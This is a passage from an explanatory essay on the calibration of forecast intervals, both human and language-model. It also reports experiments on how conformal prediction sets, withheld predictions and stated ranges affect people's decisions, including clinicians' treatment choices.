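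Random variation in width explains part of the shortfall. Suppose a buyer's 90% intervals have the right width on average, but half are 50% too narrow and half are 50% too wide. On the shop's bell curve, the narrow ones contain demand on 59% of days and the wide ones on 99%, so overall coverage is 79%. Soll and Klayman found that the main cause was that people's intervals were too narrow for what they knew, sometimes only 40% as wide as they needed to be. If errors follow a bell curve, a 90% interval cut to 40% of its proper width contains the truth 49% of the time, which is close to what Moore and Healy report.

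People who state 90% intervals may not be 90% confident in them. Teigen and Jørgensen (2005), in *When 90% confidence intervals are 50% certain*, found that people gave such intervals only about a 50% chance of containing the answer. Widths also changed little with the requested level of confidence. One possible reason, raised in the discussion of the LessWrong essay *The case for overconfidence is overstated*, is that narrower intervals are often more useful in everyday life, so people state those instead of their genuine 90% intervals. Listeners often prefer narrow intervals too. If width hardly depends on the requested level, coverage should be too low at 90% and too high at 20%. Unpublished findings of excess coverage at 20%, mentioned in the same discussion, are weak evidence for this.

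Professionals forecasting something in their own field do no better. Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, in *Managerial Miscalibration* (2013), collected more than 13,300 forecasts of stock market returns from executives over ten years. The executives' 80% intervals contained the actual return 36% of the time. If the errors were normally distributed, the intervals were little more than a third as wide as they should have been. Executives lowered the bottom end of their intervals when markets were uncertain, but coverage was still worst in those periods. Executives who gave narrow intervals for the market also tended to be too sure about their own firms.

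The 36% is less precise than it would be if the 13,300 forecasts were independent. Everyone surveyed in the same quarter was forecasting the same return, so ten years of quarterly surveys contain only about 40 outcomes, and a single crash makes nearly everyone miss. Still, the gap between 36% and 80% is large, and it agrees with the general-knowledge studies.

### Why judging an interval is easier than producing one

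Overconfidence depends heavily on the form of the question. Soll and Klayman note that people are much less overconfident when they choose between two possible answers than when they state an interval. Winman, Hansson and Juslin (2004), in *Subjective Probability Intervals*, found that people were overconfident when they produced intervals, but that the overconfidence almost disappeared when they judged the probability that the same intervals contained the answer.

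Juslin, Winman and Hansson explained this in 2007 with the naive sampling model, in which people recall a small sample of similar cases and describe it accurately but treat it as if it matched the whole population. Suppose the buyer remembers four comparable days and reports their lowest and highest demand as a 90% interval. Four days are too few to include most of the extremes, and by the ranking argument behind Wilks's tolerance limits, demand on a fifth day falls within that interval with probability 3/5, or 60%.

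Now suppose the manager asks how likely demand is to fall between 34 and 66 units. The buyer can answer with the share of the four remembered days on which demand was in that range. Each day has a 90% chance of qualifying, so the share averages 90%. Any single answer will be rough, since four days allow only 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, but the answers will not be too high on average.

The same holds for the buyer's own interval if the buyer judges it later from four other days. The average answer would then be 60%, the interval's actual coverage. This could help explain why people give 90% intervals only about a 50% chance of containing the true value. But if the buyer recalled the same four days, the answer would be 100%, so asking people to check their own intervals helps only if they think of new cases.

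Winman and colleagues also used the finding to develop a method in which the questioner proposes an interval, asks for its probability, and adjusts the interval until the stated probability reaches the target.

### Asking for a distribution in bins

A forecaster can also state a whole distribution and let someone else read the interval off it. Haran developed a method of this kind in a doctoral dissertation, under the name Subjective Probability Interval Estimates, or SPIES. The questioner divides the full range of possible values into bins, and the forecaster gives each bin a probability. The buyer might answer as follows:

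| Daily demand | Probability |
|---|---|
| Below 30 | 5% |
| 30 to 40 | 15% |
| 40 to 50 | 30% |
| 50 to 60 | 30% |
| 60 to 70 | 15% |
| Above 70 | 5% |

The central 90% interval is then 30 to 70, but the same buyer might have said "42 to 58" if asked for an interval directly.

Haran, Moore and Morewedge published the bin method in 2010. Haran reports that ordinary 90% intervals typically contain the true value about 50% of the time, and that using bins reduces this overprecision and sometimes eliminates it. In the 2010 experiments, people who had used the bins first also gave better ordinary intervals afterwards, which suggests that the bins made them consider values they would otherwise have ignored. The naive sampling model also predicts an improvement, because each bin is an interval that people are given to judge.

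The advantage may instead arise because people spread probability over whatever bins they see. If the table had run from 0 to 500 units, the buyer might have put some probability near 500 only because a bin was there. Haran, Moore and Morewedge found that the advantage persisted when they changed the range and the size of the bins, which counts against this explanation. But a fair comparison of the two forms also needs a measure that penalises width, such as the interval score.

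### Coverage of language models' intervals

Language models can state intervals for almost any quantity, and researchers repeatedly measured the coverage of these intervals in 2025 and 2026. The last column below gives the factor by which the intervals would have to be widened to reach their stated coverage, assuming errors follow a normal distribution. This factor allows a rough comparison between intervals stated at different levels.

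| Date and questions | Models | Stated | Actual | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025, orders of magnitude | GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a small Grok model | 99% | about 65% | 2.8 |
| April 2026, population statistics | 11, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 | 95% | 9% to 44% | 3.4 to 17 |
| April 2026, figures in the news | 11, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 | 90% | 61.5% to 79.1% | 1.3 to 1.9 |
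| November 2026, results of economic studies | GPT-5.1 | 80% | 65.3% | 1.4 |
| November 2026, results of economic studies | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.8, Claude Fable 5, GPT-6 Astra | 80% | 74.7% to 82.9% | 0.9 to 1.1 |

The early models' intervals hardly changed with the confidence level requested. *Gauging Overprecision in LLMs* (Bahaj, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini for intervals at five levels from 60% to 95% and found no correlation between level and width. The first row of the table comes from *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025), which used estimation puzzles such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. GPT-4o-mini's 90% intervals contained the answer 63% of the time, its 95% intervals 59% of the time and its 99% intervals 64% of the time.

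In a hypothesis similar to the naive sampling model, Epstein and colleagues propose that each time a model answers, it behaves as if it had access to only a random slice of its own distribution, containing a share β of the probability. Even an interval that covers the whole slice would then have coverage of only β, so asking for a 99% interval instead of a 90% one would increase coverage only slightly.

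They also tried the equivalent of bins, building a set from the probabilities GPT-4o-mini assigned to each possible whole-number answer instead of asking it for an interval. Coverage rose to 85%, 89% and 90% at the three levels. The interval score, where lower is better, improved at 95% and 99%. At 90% it worsened from 27.9 to 33.3, because the extra width raised the score by more than the extra coverage lowered it.

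Asking a model to state a distribution in words is less reliable. In *OpenEstimate*, Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) had models including GPT-4o and o4-mini choose a distribution and its parameters for 178 statistics about health, pay and company finance. A calibrated bell curve has 80% of true values within 1.3 standard deviations of its mean. For company finance, it took about three standard deviations to cover 80% even with the best models, so they were overconfident. For pay, the models were underconfident. Asking for quantiles instead of parameters made no important difference.

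The second row of the table shows the worst coverage. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked models for quantities such as the percentage of Germans who are extremely conscientious. In one example question, they requested a "95% confidence interval" for the percentage. A model could take this to mean the survey's margin of sampling error, which is usually much smaller than the model's uncertainty about the answer. This may explain some of the shortfall in coverage, although nobody has tested it.

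*QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested models on 1,000 questions about figures that became known between September 2025 and January 2026, such as the year's shortfall in silver supply. The models could search an archive of older news. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest coverage (79.1%) and DeepSeek v3.2 the lowest (61.5%). Most models covered more than 80% of answers between 1 and 10, but fewer than 65% of those above 100,000. GPT-5.4's coverage fell from 75% to 68% when it was not asked for 90% coverage.

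The newest models did much better in Vivalt (2026), *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, where they read the published plans of economic studies and forecast 10% and 90% quantiles for the results. Of the six models, only GPT-5.1 had coverage that differed from 80% by more than chance could explain. Errors also tended to be larger when the intervals were wider, so readers could use the widths to judge which results were hard to predict.

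It is hard to tell how much of this improvement comes from better models. GPT-5.1 needed a widening factor of about 1.4 both here and on the news questions, which suggests that the two tests were equally hard and that later models are better. But Claude Opus 4.6 would have needed about 1.5 on the news questions and at most 1.1 here, so the questions or the instructions must matter too. Vivalt instructed the models to allow for both their uncertainty about the effect and the sampling error in the study. The results also come from only 21 to 36 papers per model, all with detailed plans that may have made their results easier to forecast.

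Good coverage in one task does not carry over to others. *CausalDS* (2026) tested models that analyse data and state 95% intervals for the average effect of a treatment. Coverage was below 95% for every model. In 72% of the misses, the interval was in roughly the right place but too narrow.

### Extra reasoning

Many recent models can use more computation on a question before answering, but this has had small and inconsistent effects on their intervals. In Qin and Andriushchenko's tests of 90% intervals, going from low to high effort raised coverage from 65% to 73% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 63% to 65% for Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5.1's coverage rose from 77% at low effort to 78% at medium effort, then fell to 76% at high effort.

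Hobor and colleagues found that more effort made intervals wider relative to the estimates without significantly changing coverage. Coverage depended far more on the choice of model. It was 43% for Claude Opus 4.5 and under 10% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Renda and colleagues also found no important effect of effort. More thought may not help much if the model lacks the relevant facts or is bad at turning its uncertainty into a range.

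### Stated probabilities compared with intervals

It may be easier for language models, as for people, to judge a given range than to produce one. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) gave models a person's sex and minimum age and asked them to guess the age at death. The models then stated the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth, and US life tables gave the correct probability. Five reasoning models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, stated 53.5% on average, when the correct figure was 54.2%. Six chat models, including GPT-4o, stated 66.5% on average, when the correct figure was 52.8%.

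These averages combine errors in both directions. For the one-year range, the models gave an average probability of 34.2%, but the true probability was 9.6%. They tended to be underconfident on easy questions. The experiment also does not isolate the effect of format, because the models did not produce intervals for the same questions.

Stated probabilities can be as overconfident as intervals. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a model gave the probability that it would solve each of 87 mathematical conjectures. Its probabilities averaged 62%, but it solved nine of the conjectures, or 10%. Its average squared error was 0.35, whereas answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. The probabilities were still informative, since the model gave a solved conjecture a higher probability than an unsolved one about 71% of the time.

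Accurate forecasts can still be poorly calibrated. In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) tested models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 on 287 yes-or-no questions about future events. With search tools, the best models matched the prices on a prediction market, where people bet on such events. Wang and colleagues warn that a forecaster can separate likely from unlikely events well and still be overconfident, which matters to anyone who weighs the probability against possible losses.

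### Correcting intervals from past hits and misses

Someone else can use a forecaster's record to correct the next interval. Suppose the buyer's past 90% intervals contained demand only 60% of the time. If errors follow a bell curve around the middle of the interval, a 60% interval extends 0.84 standard deviations to each side and a 90% interval extends 1.645. The manager can therefore correct the next interval by multiplying its width by 1.645/0.84, or about 1.95. The interval of 42 to 58 becomes 34 to 66.

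The hit rate alone is not quite enough to set the factor, which also depends on how far outside the intervals the misses fell. If errors instead follow an exponential distribution on each side, so that large ones are more common, the factor is 2.5 and the interval becomes 30 to 70. With a record of the actual outcomes, the manager does not have to guess the shape of the distribution and can use split conformal prediction, treating the buyer as the model. The score is the distance between the outcome and the interval's midpoint, divided by half the interval's width, and the cut-off is the factor to use.

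Hobor and colleagues scaled the language models' intervals in this way, and coverage came close to 95% in most cases. Epstein and colleagues instead moved both ends outwards by a fixed amount. This was reasonable because all their answers were powers of ten, but it would not suit questions whose answers range from percentages to salaries. At the 99% level, the adjustment brought coverage close to its target and reduced GPT-4o-mini's interval score from 238 to 109.

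The correction needs a long enough record. If the buyer has stated only 20 intervals and 12 were hits, the standard error of the hit rate is 11 percentage points. Hit rates within one standard error of that result give bell-curve factors from about 1.6 to 2.5.

The questions used to learn the factor must also resemble the new ones. In the tests by Qin and Andriushchenko, coverage fell as the answers grew larger, so a factor learned from small quantities would leave intervals for large ones too narrow. The factor must also be learned again for each new version of a language model. GPT-5.1's factor in Vivalt's test was about 1.4, and applying it to a newer model whose 80% intervals already had 80% coverage would raise their coverage to about 92%.

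People may respond to the correction itself. A buyer who learns that the manager doubles every interval could start stating narrower ones. The psychologist Jon Baron, in a reply printed in *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50% subjective probability ranges* (2025), doubts that any mathematical fix will work consistently for people, because the problem is psychological. He thinks asking differently might help a lot, which fits the results with bins and given intervals.

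Widening an interval also adds no knowledge about the answer. If errors follow a bell curve, Claude Haiku 4.5's 95% intervals in the study by Hobor and colleagues would have to be about 16 times as wide to contain the true value 95% of the time. An answer of "17% to 23%" would then become "0% to 69%".

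## Experiments on prediction sets as advice to people

A prediction set with the right coverage can still be poor advice if people choose badly from it. Babbar, Bhatt and Weller found in 2022 that people said they trusted conformal sets more than single suggestions, but the study had only 15 people in each group, too few to tell whether the sets made them more accurate. Larger trials followed over the next two years.

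### Conformal sets compared with a fixed list

Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, recruited 450 people online and gave each of them one of three tasks. Some named an object in a photograph taken from an awkward angle and shown for 0.22 seconds, others picked the emotion in a Reddit comment, and the rest picked the kind of thing a name in a Wikipedia sentence referred to. Within each task, a third of the people had no help, a third saw a model's three most likely labels, and a third saw a conformal set. The lists and the sets had about the same coverage, and the people who saw them knew the coverage level. They could still choose any label, and saw the correct answer after each response.

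| | Photographs | Emotions | Names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible labels | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Average size of conformal set | 1.68 | 2.49 | 1.82 |
| Coverage of conformal sets | 94.1% | 91.8% | 98.2% |
| Coverage of lists of three | 95.0% | 94.4% | 98.3% |
| Effect of list over no help | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Effect of set over no help | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Effect of set over list | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

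The effects are differences in average accuracy divided by the standard deviation of accuracy between people. For emotions, people were right 59.1% of the time with conformal sets and 55.4% with lists, which is an effect of 0.4. Every effect in the table is statistically significant except the effect of the list for photographs.

The sets did not reliably save time. People with conformal sets were clearly faster than the other groups at classifying names, but speeds did not differ significantly in the other two tasks. For emotions, the group without help was fastest. The time it takes to read a set may cancel out the benefit of a shorter list.

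People were less accurate when the set was larger, partly because harder examples tend to have larger sets. People without help also did worse on those examples. To vary set size separately from difficulty, Cresswell and colleagues repeated the emotions task with sets that averaged 2.77 labels instead of 2.49. Accuracy fell from 59.1% to 56.9%, mainly because fewer sets contained a single label. The drop is about 1.2 standard errors, so chance could explain it.

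In the photograph task, Cresswell and colleagues compared a model with 61.1% accuracy and one with 83.3%. The stronger model raised people's accuracy much more when they saw conformal sets than when they saw lists. It produced many more sets with a single label, whereas the list had three labels however confident the model was.

Conformal sets are shorter on average than the lists, and their length shows how uncertain the model is. The trial can't separate the effects of these two differences. A cleaner test of the uncertainty signal would give all participants the same three labels and tell half the participants how many labels the conformal set contained.

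There is some evidence that people noticed the signal. They chose a label from the conformal set in 95%, 92% and 99% of cases in the three tasks, close to the stated coverage of 94%, 92% and 98%. With lists, they relied on the suggestions slightly more than the coverage justified in the first two tasks. But people could match the overall rate and still choose labels outside the set in the wrong cases.

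In two of the tasks, the model alone was more accurate than the people it was helping. On emotions, its most likely label was right 67.2% of the time, compared with 59.1% for people with conformal sets. On names, its accuracy was 91.1%, which was also higher than theirs. On photographs, every group of people was more accurate than the model, including the group without help. The trial shows that sets are better than fixed lists for people who will make the decision anyway, but not that involving a person gives the most accurate answer.

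### Conformal sets compared with confidence scores

Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, used a harder task, with 1,000 possible labels. They divided 600 people into four groups. One had no help, one saw the model's most likely label, one saw its ten most likely labels, and one saw a 95% conformal set. The displays with one and ten labels included the model's confidence scores, so this trial also comes close to comparing sets with probabilities.

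Each person labelled 16 images. Four resembled the model's training images, and the other twelve had heavy distortions such as blur, frost or snow. Half of the images were easy for the model and half were hard. The table shows the results for the hard distorted images. "Shown" is the share of images for which the display contained the true label.

| Help | Accuracy, smaller sets | Shown | Accuracy, larger sets | Shown |
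|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6% | – | 52.2% | – |
| One label with score | 16.9% | 0% | 40.9% | 10% |
| Ten labels with scores | 36.3% | 60% | 30.1% | 20% |
| Conformal set | 45.1% | 90% | 51.1% | 90% |

The smaller sets averaged 30 labels and the larger ones 91. Conformal sets did better than the other displays because, unlike the lists, they could grow when the model was uncertain, so they usually still contained the true label. The coverage guarantee did not ensure that they would, because it does not hold for images unlike the calibration images. With other selections of distorted images, coverage was about 80%.

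The smaller sets nearly doubled accuracy over no help, but the larger ones made no difference. Searching through 91 labels may be little easier than searching without help. People also found the images with larger sets easier, getting 52.2% of them right unaided, so there was less room for improvement. Images that are hard for the model, and so get larger sets, are not always hard for people.

On the easy distorted images, the order was reversed. People were right 89.6% of the time with one label, 85.7% with ten and 79.5% with conformal sets. The model's first choice was correct for all of these images, so every additional label was wrong and could mislead people.

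On hard images without distortion, smaller sets again did best. Accuracy was 74.2% with sets averaging 8 labels, 64.5% with ten labels and 55.6% with one, although the uncertainty ranges overlapped. With sets averaging about 52 labels, it was 52.8%. Many mistakes on undistorted images happened even though the true label was among the suggestions. This was true of 60% of the mistakes people made with conformal sets and 80% of those they made with ten labels.

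Across all images, accuracy was 41% with no help, 63% with one label, 64% with ten labels and 66% with conformal sets. These averages depend heavily on the mix of images, three quarters of which were distorted. A service that mostly received clear, easy photographs might do better to show one label.

The trial doesn't settle whether sets are better than probabilities. The scores were poorly calibrated for the hard distorted images, and the conditions compared differed in the number of labels as well as in whether scores were shown. The sets also listed labels in order of the model's confidence, which is information a plain set doesn't give. A direct test would show the same labels with and without calibrated probabilities. Hullman and colleagues wrote in 2025 that there was still no clear account of how conformal sets affect decisions compared with other ways of showing uncertainty.

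### Requiring people to choose from the set

In both of these trials, people could ignore the set. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) tested what happens when they cannot. Its 2,751 participants gave 194,407 answers, sorting 1,200 noisy photographs into 16 categories. In the strict version, people had to choose a label from the set. In the lenient version, they could also select "Other" and then choose any label. If the set was empty, both versions allowed every label.

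People were right 76.0% of the time on their own, and the model was right 84.8% of the time. Requiring people to choose from the prediction set (the strict version) gave higher accuracy than letting them answer outside it (the lenient version) at every coverage level that was a serious candidate. This is surprising, because people using the lenient version could still answer correctly when the set did not contain the right answer.

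Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez examined the lenient answers to explain the difference in accuracy. People sometimes found the true label outside the set, but more often they answered wrongly when the set contained it. These errors include picking another label from the set, which the strict version also allows, so they explain only part of the difference. The difference itself holds regardless of the explanation.

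When people must choose from the set, their accuracy is

coverage × share of correct choices when the set contains the true label.

Raising coverage makes a set more likely to contain the right answer, but it also makes sets larger, which tends to make people less likely to pick the right answer when it is there. Suppose that when the set contains the right answer, a doctor picks it 82% of the time at 98% coverage, 95% of the time from smaller sets at 92% coverage, and always from single labels at 80% coverage. Overall accuracy is then 80%, 87% and 80%. The best coverage level depends on how well people choose, so it need not be a conventional figure such as 90% or 95%.

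### Finding the best coverage level

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez calibrated their sets on 120 photographs, so there were at most 120 different cut-offs to compare. Testing each one separately would take many answers, so they reduced the number needed by assuming that a smaller set is never harder to use, provided it still contains the true label.

Suppose a patient has illness B, and the possible sets are {A}, {A, B} and {A, B, C}. If the doctor correctly picks B from {A, B, C}, the assumption implies that the doctor would also have picked B from {A, B}, but could not have picked it from {A}. If the doctor wrongly picks A from {A, B}, the assumption implies that the doctor would also have been wrong with {A, B, C}. In either case, one answer is enough to infer whether the doctor would have been right with each of the three sets.

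The search starts with the middle cut-off. Each answer gives the result for at least about half of the remaining cut-offs, and the search continues with the middle one of those still without a result. About seven answers are therefore enough to get one result for each of 120 cut-offs. After repeated rounds, the program drops any cut-off whose accuracy is clearly below another's. With m cut-offs and T planned answers, the expected number of correct answers lost over the first t answers grows no faster than √(t log m log T), compared with √(m t log T) for standard methods.

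Nobody can check the assumption for an individual, because a person who has answered a question with one set can't come to it fresh with another. On average, people were more accurate with smaller sets that contained the true label, except on easy images, where they were nearly always right. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez also scrambled the recorded results so that they often violated the assumption. Even when they did this for every image, accuracy at the chosen cut-off was only 3.8% below the best available.

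The best level also depends on who is using the sets. In their work on rare plant species, Ding and colleagues simulated two extreme users. One always recognises the true label when it is in the set, so this user's accuracy equals coverage and a large set does no harm. The other picks at random, so a set of ten labels gives a 10% chance of success at best. Botanists are presumably closer to the first and hikers to the second. In these simulations, dividing the model's probabilities by each species' frequency improved accuracy for the worst-served species and reduced it only slightly for the best-served.

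Simulations can compare many designs with little effort, but they depend on a model of how people choose. *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts* (2025), for example, selects several people to choose from a prediction set and takes a majority vote. It simulates their choices from the mistakes people made when they labelled the same kind of images earlier. Such a simulation can't show whether people would behave differently after seeing the set.

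### When the set excludes an answer the person knew

Requiring people to choose from a prediction set can lead someone who would have been right alone to answer incorrectly. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) call this counterfactual harm in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*.

Average accuracy does not show how often this happens. Suppose doctors diagnose 760 of 1,000 patients correctly on their own and 850 with prediction sets. The sets might have corrected 100 wrong diagnoses and made 10 correct ones wrong, or corrected 190 and made 100 wrong. Average accuracy is the same in both cases, but ten times as many patients are worse off in the second.

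If smaller sets are never harder to use, harm can occur only when the person would have been right alone and the set leaves out the true label. A hospital can therefore estimate the harm before anyone uses the system, by comparing doctors' unaided diagnoses with the sets they would have seen. To keep expected harm below a limit h, it chooses the smallest sets for which

(number of harmed calibration cases + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ h,

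where n is the number of calibration cases. With 99 cases and a limit of 5%, the sets may harm at most four of them. With a limit of 1%, they may not harm any. As with coverage, the guarantee is an average and requires new cases to resemble old ones.

If smaller sets are easier only on average, the calculation gives only a range for the harm, because a doctor who would have chosen B unaided might then choose A from the set {A, B}. The upper end of the range adds every case in which the person was wrong alone and the set contained the true label. If these make up 15% of cases and the simple estimate of harm is 2%, the true figure could be anywhere from 2% to 17%. Straitouri and colleagues acknowledge that the range is often wide.

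They applied the method to the noisy photographs, using five image models. Every system that restricted people's choices caused some harm, and the most accurate ones exceeded a harm limit of 1%. They also compared their simulated results for one model with the answers of the 2,751 people. The simulated accuracy was somewhat off, but the simulation showed the same trade-off between accuracy and harm.

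Their definition counts all mistakes as equally harmful. Advice can still cause harm when people are free to choose. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, people could reject the model's single suggestion, yet they did worse with the suggestion than with no help on hard, distorted images with smaller prediction sets.

### Unequal benefit across groups

Sets can also improve people's accuracy much more on some groups of cases than on others. Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, measured this disparate impact as the largest difference in accuracy gain between groups. If sets raised accuracy from 80% to 90% for one group of patients and from 50% to 53% for another, the disparate impact would be 7 percentage points.

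In randomised trials on three tasks, some people had no help, while others saw prediction sets with a single cut-off, sets with a separate cut-off for each group, or sets designed to have a certain average size. As the researchers had predicted, sets with a single cut-off did not help all groups equally. Separate cut-offs, which give every group the same coverage, made the inequality worse.

The likely reason is that separate cut-offs enlarge the sets for the group that is harder for the model and shrink them for the easier group. People are more accurate with small sets, so the group that was already easier benefits more. Cresswell and colleagues recommend equalising set size across groups instead of coverage, because the benefits were more equal when set sizes were more equal.

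This conflicts with the case for calibrating each group separately, which guards against any group's sets omitting the true label too often. Which aim matters more depends on how people use the sets. In these trials, people could choose any label, so they could still answer correctly when the set omitted the true one. If they had to choose from the set, a group with 70% coverage could be at most 70% accurate, however short its sets were. Equal benefit is also not enough by itself, because a system that helps nobody has no disparate impact.

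### Sets that a person and a model build together

Another way to protect what the person knows is to let the person go first. *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025) presents a method in which the person proposes a set, and the model then removes unlikely labels and adds likely ones that are missing. The method is designed to drop the true label at most a share ε of the time when the person's set contains it, and to add it at least a share 1 − δ of the time when the person's set misses it.

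Noorani and colleagues proved that, among prediction sets that meet both targets, those with the smallest average size use two probability cut-offs, one for labels the person proposed and one for all others. Suppose a doctor proposes illnesses B and C for a patient, and the model gives probabilities of 88% for A, 10% for B and 2% for C. If proposed illnesses need a probability of at least 5% and others at least 30%, the final set is {A, B}.

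The forecaster finds the cut-offs by split conformal calibration. One comes from past cases in which the person's set contained the true label, and the other from cases in which it did not. The better the person is, the longer the second group takes to collect. A finite cut-off that recovers 90% of missed labels requires at least nine past misses. A doctor whose sets contain the true illness 97% of the time would need to see about 300 patients to produce nine misses.

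The table shows some of the results, with coverage followed by average set size.

| Task | Person | Person and model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very noisy photographs | 80%, 2.00 | 90%, 1.49 | 91%, 1.65 |
| Less noisy photographs | 93%, 1.00 | 98%, 1.43 | 98%, 2.27 |
| Diagnosis with GPT-5 | 87%, 1.95 | 93%, 1.65 | 93%, 1.95 |
| Diagnosis with GPT-4o | 87%, 1.95 | 93%, 3.14 | 90%, 9.12 |

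The 90% in the first row comes from the method's targets. The person's sets contained the true label for about 80% of photographs. The method aimed to keep the true label in 95% of those cases and add it in 70% of the others, which gives 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70%, or 90%.

The joint sets were smaller than the model's own sets at similar coverage, so the human proposals added information. But no one made these proposals in a live trial. For the photographs, Noorani and colleagues used the most common answers from several people, which may be better than one person's. For the diagnoses, a rule-based program supplied the "human" list for synthetic patients.

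Real people might also change their proposals once they know a model will correct them. Noorani and colleagues allow for this with an online version of their method that adjusts each cut-off after every relevant outcome. It keeps both error rates near their targets in the long run, whatever people do.

The method can still delete an answer that the person had good reason to include. In the earlier example, a rash that only the doctor notices makes C the most likely illness, but the model still gives C a probability of 2%, so the method would delete it from the doctor's set. The limit on such deletions applies to all patients together, not separately to patients with the rash.

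A better prediction set does not guarantee a better final decision, because someone still has to choose from it. Noorani and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

### Clinicians and withheld predictions

Most of these experiments asked members of the public to name one label and counted every mistake equally, so they tested sets as shortlists. In the diagnosis example, however, the set {A, B} was useful because a broad treatment works against both illnesses, which doesn't help someone who has to name either A or B. A set might therefore improve treatment without making diagnoses more accurate. It might also raise accuracy and still do harm if the remaining mistakes were the dangerous ones.

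Clinicians may use sets differently from the public because they know more about the labels and have more information of their own. Straitouri and colleagues mention a Google tool that suggests several possible skin conditions from photographs and a patient's history. In a study by Jain and others, the tool improved physicians' and nurses' diagnoses in one of every 8 to 10 cases.

In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) studied a related question with 259 clinicians in nine US states: what happens if a model withholds its prediction when it would be harmful? The clinicians read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, a dangerous form of breathing difficulty. It could be caused by any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, each of which has its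 own standard treatment. The model scored each possible cause from 0 to 100.

Each clinician treated three patients without the model and then six with it. One group saw all of the model's scores. For the other group, the researchers replaced the wrong predictions, and a few correct ones, with a message that the model deferred to the clinician. The researchers used the known diagnoses to decide what to withhold, so the trial tested how clinicians respond when a prediction is withheld, not whether a conformal method could find the doubtful cases. The results below are for the conditions with withheld or potentially harmful predictions.

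| | No model | Harmful predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Treatment was clearly worse when clinicians saw wrong predictions. When those predictions were withheld, unneeded treatments fell back to the level without the model, but clinicians still missed more needed treatments than they did without it. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken a withheld prediction as a sign that the patient did not have the condition, even though every clinician in this group had confirmed beforehand that the patient might or might not have it. The scores for the other conditions may also have distracted them.

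The size of the effect is somewhat uncertain because both groups always judged the three patients without the model first. Tiredness or practice could therefore have contributed to the rise in missed treatments, which was about the same in both groups. The order can't explain the difference in unneeded treatments between the groups, because both saw their cases in the same sequence.

Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used a decision support tool in their practice, and by 2 points among those who had. Experience with these tools may teach people how to interpret silence. But the clinicians with that experience were also older and more often physicians, and the trial was too small to test the difference.

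The trial used scores instead of prediction sets, but its result implies that a hospital reporting only informative sets cannot assume doctors who receive no set will decide as they would have without the model. Simulations of these systems usually make that assumption. Even when a set is shown, it leaves out some illnesses. Leaving an illness out of a 90% set is meant as evidence against it, whereas the absence of a score in the trial was not meant as evidence at all, so a display that includes both kinds of omission needs to distinguish them.

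## How the public reads ranges, storm cones and fan charts

Most people who see a storm map or an inflation forecast have had no training in reading it, and they face many different decisions. They also may not judge a range only by whether it contains the outcome. In 1995, Ilan Yaniv and Dean Foster reported in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* that people who knew the right answer often preferred a narrow interval that missed it to a wide one that contained it. If a shop sold 55 units, its buyer might think better of a forecaster who had said "48 to 52" than of one who had said "34 to 66".

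Yaniv and Foster explained this as a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness. In their model, a listener gives an interval a penalty of

|y − m| / g + α × ln g,

where y is the outcome, m the interval's midpoint and g its width. The first term measures the error in multiples of the width, so it is more lenient towards vague forecasts. The second penalises the width itself, and α is the weight that the listener gives to it. (It is unrelated to the α in 1 − α.)

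If that weight is 1 and demand is 55, the penalty is 2.6 for "48 to 52" and 3.6 for "34 to 66". The wide interval gets the lower penalty only when demand is more than about 9.5 units from 50. The interval score also penalises width, but it penalises a miss far more heavily. For a demand of 55, it favours the wide interval, with a score of 32 against 64 for the narrow one.

A forecaster who wanted to please such listeners would choose the width that minimises their average penalty. That width is the average error divided by the weight. On the shop's bell curve, the average error is 8 units, so with a weight of 1 the most pleasing interval is 46 to 54, which contains demand on only 31% of days. Listeners would like a true 90% interval best only if the weight fell to about 0.24. Their reactions could therefore teach forecasters to state intervals that are too narrow.

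Preferring a narrow range that missed the outcome can be reasonable. A listener who already knows the outcome may want to know which forecaster knows more, and someone whose narrow range came within 5 units may be worth consulting again. But a buyer who has to order stock before knowing the outcome needs to know how far demand could stray from 50, and "48 to 52" understates that.

### Temperatures and bus arrivals

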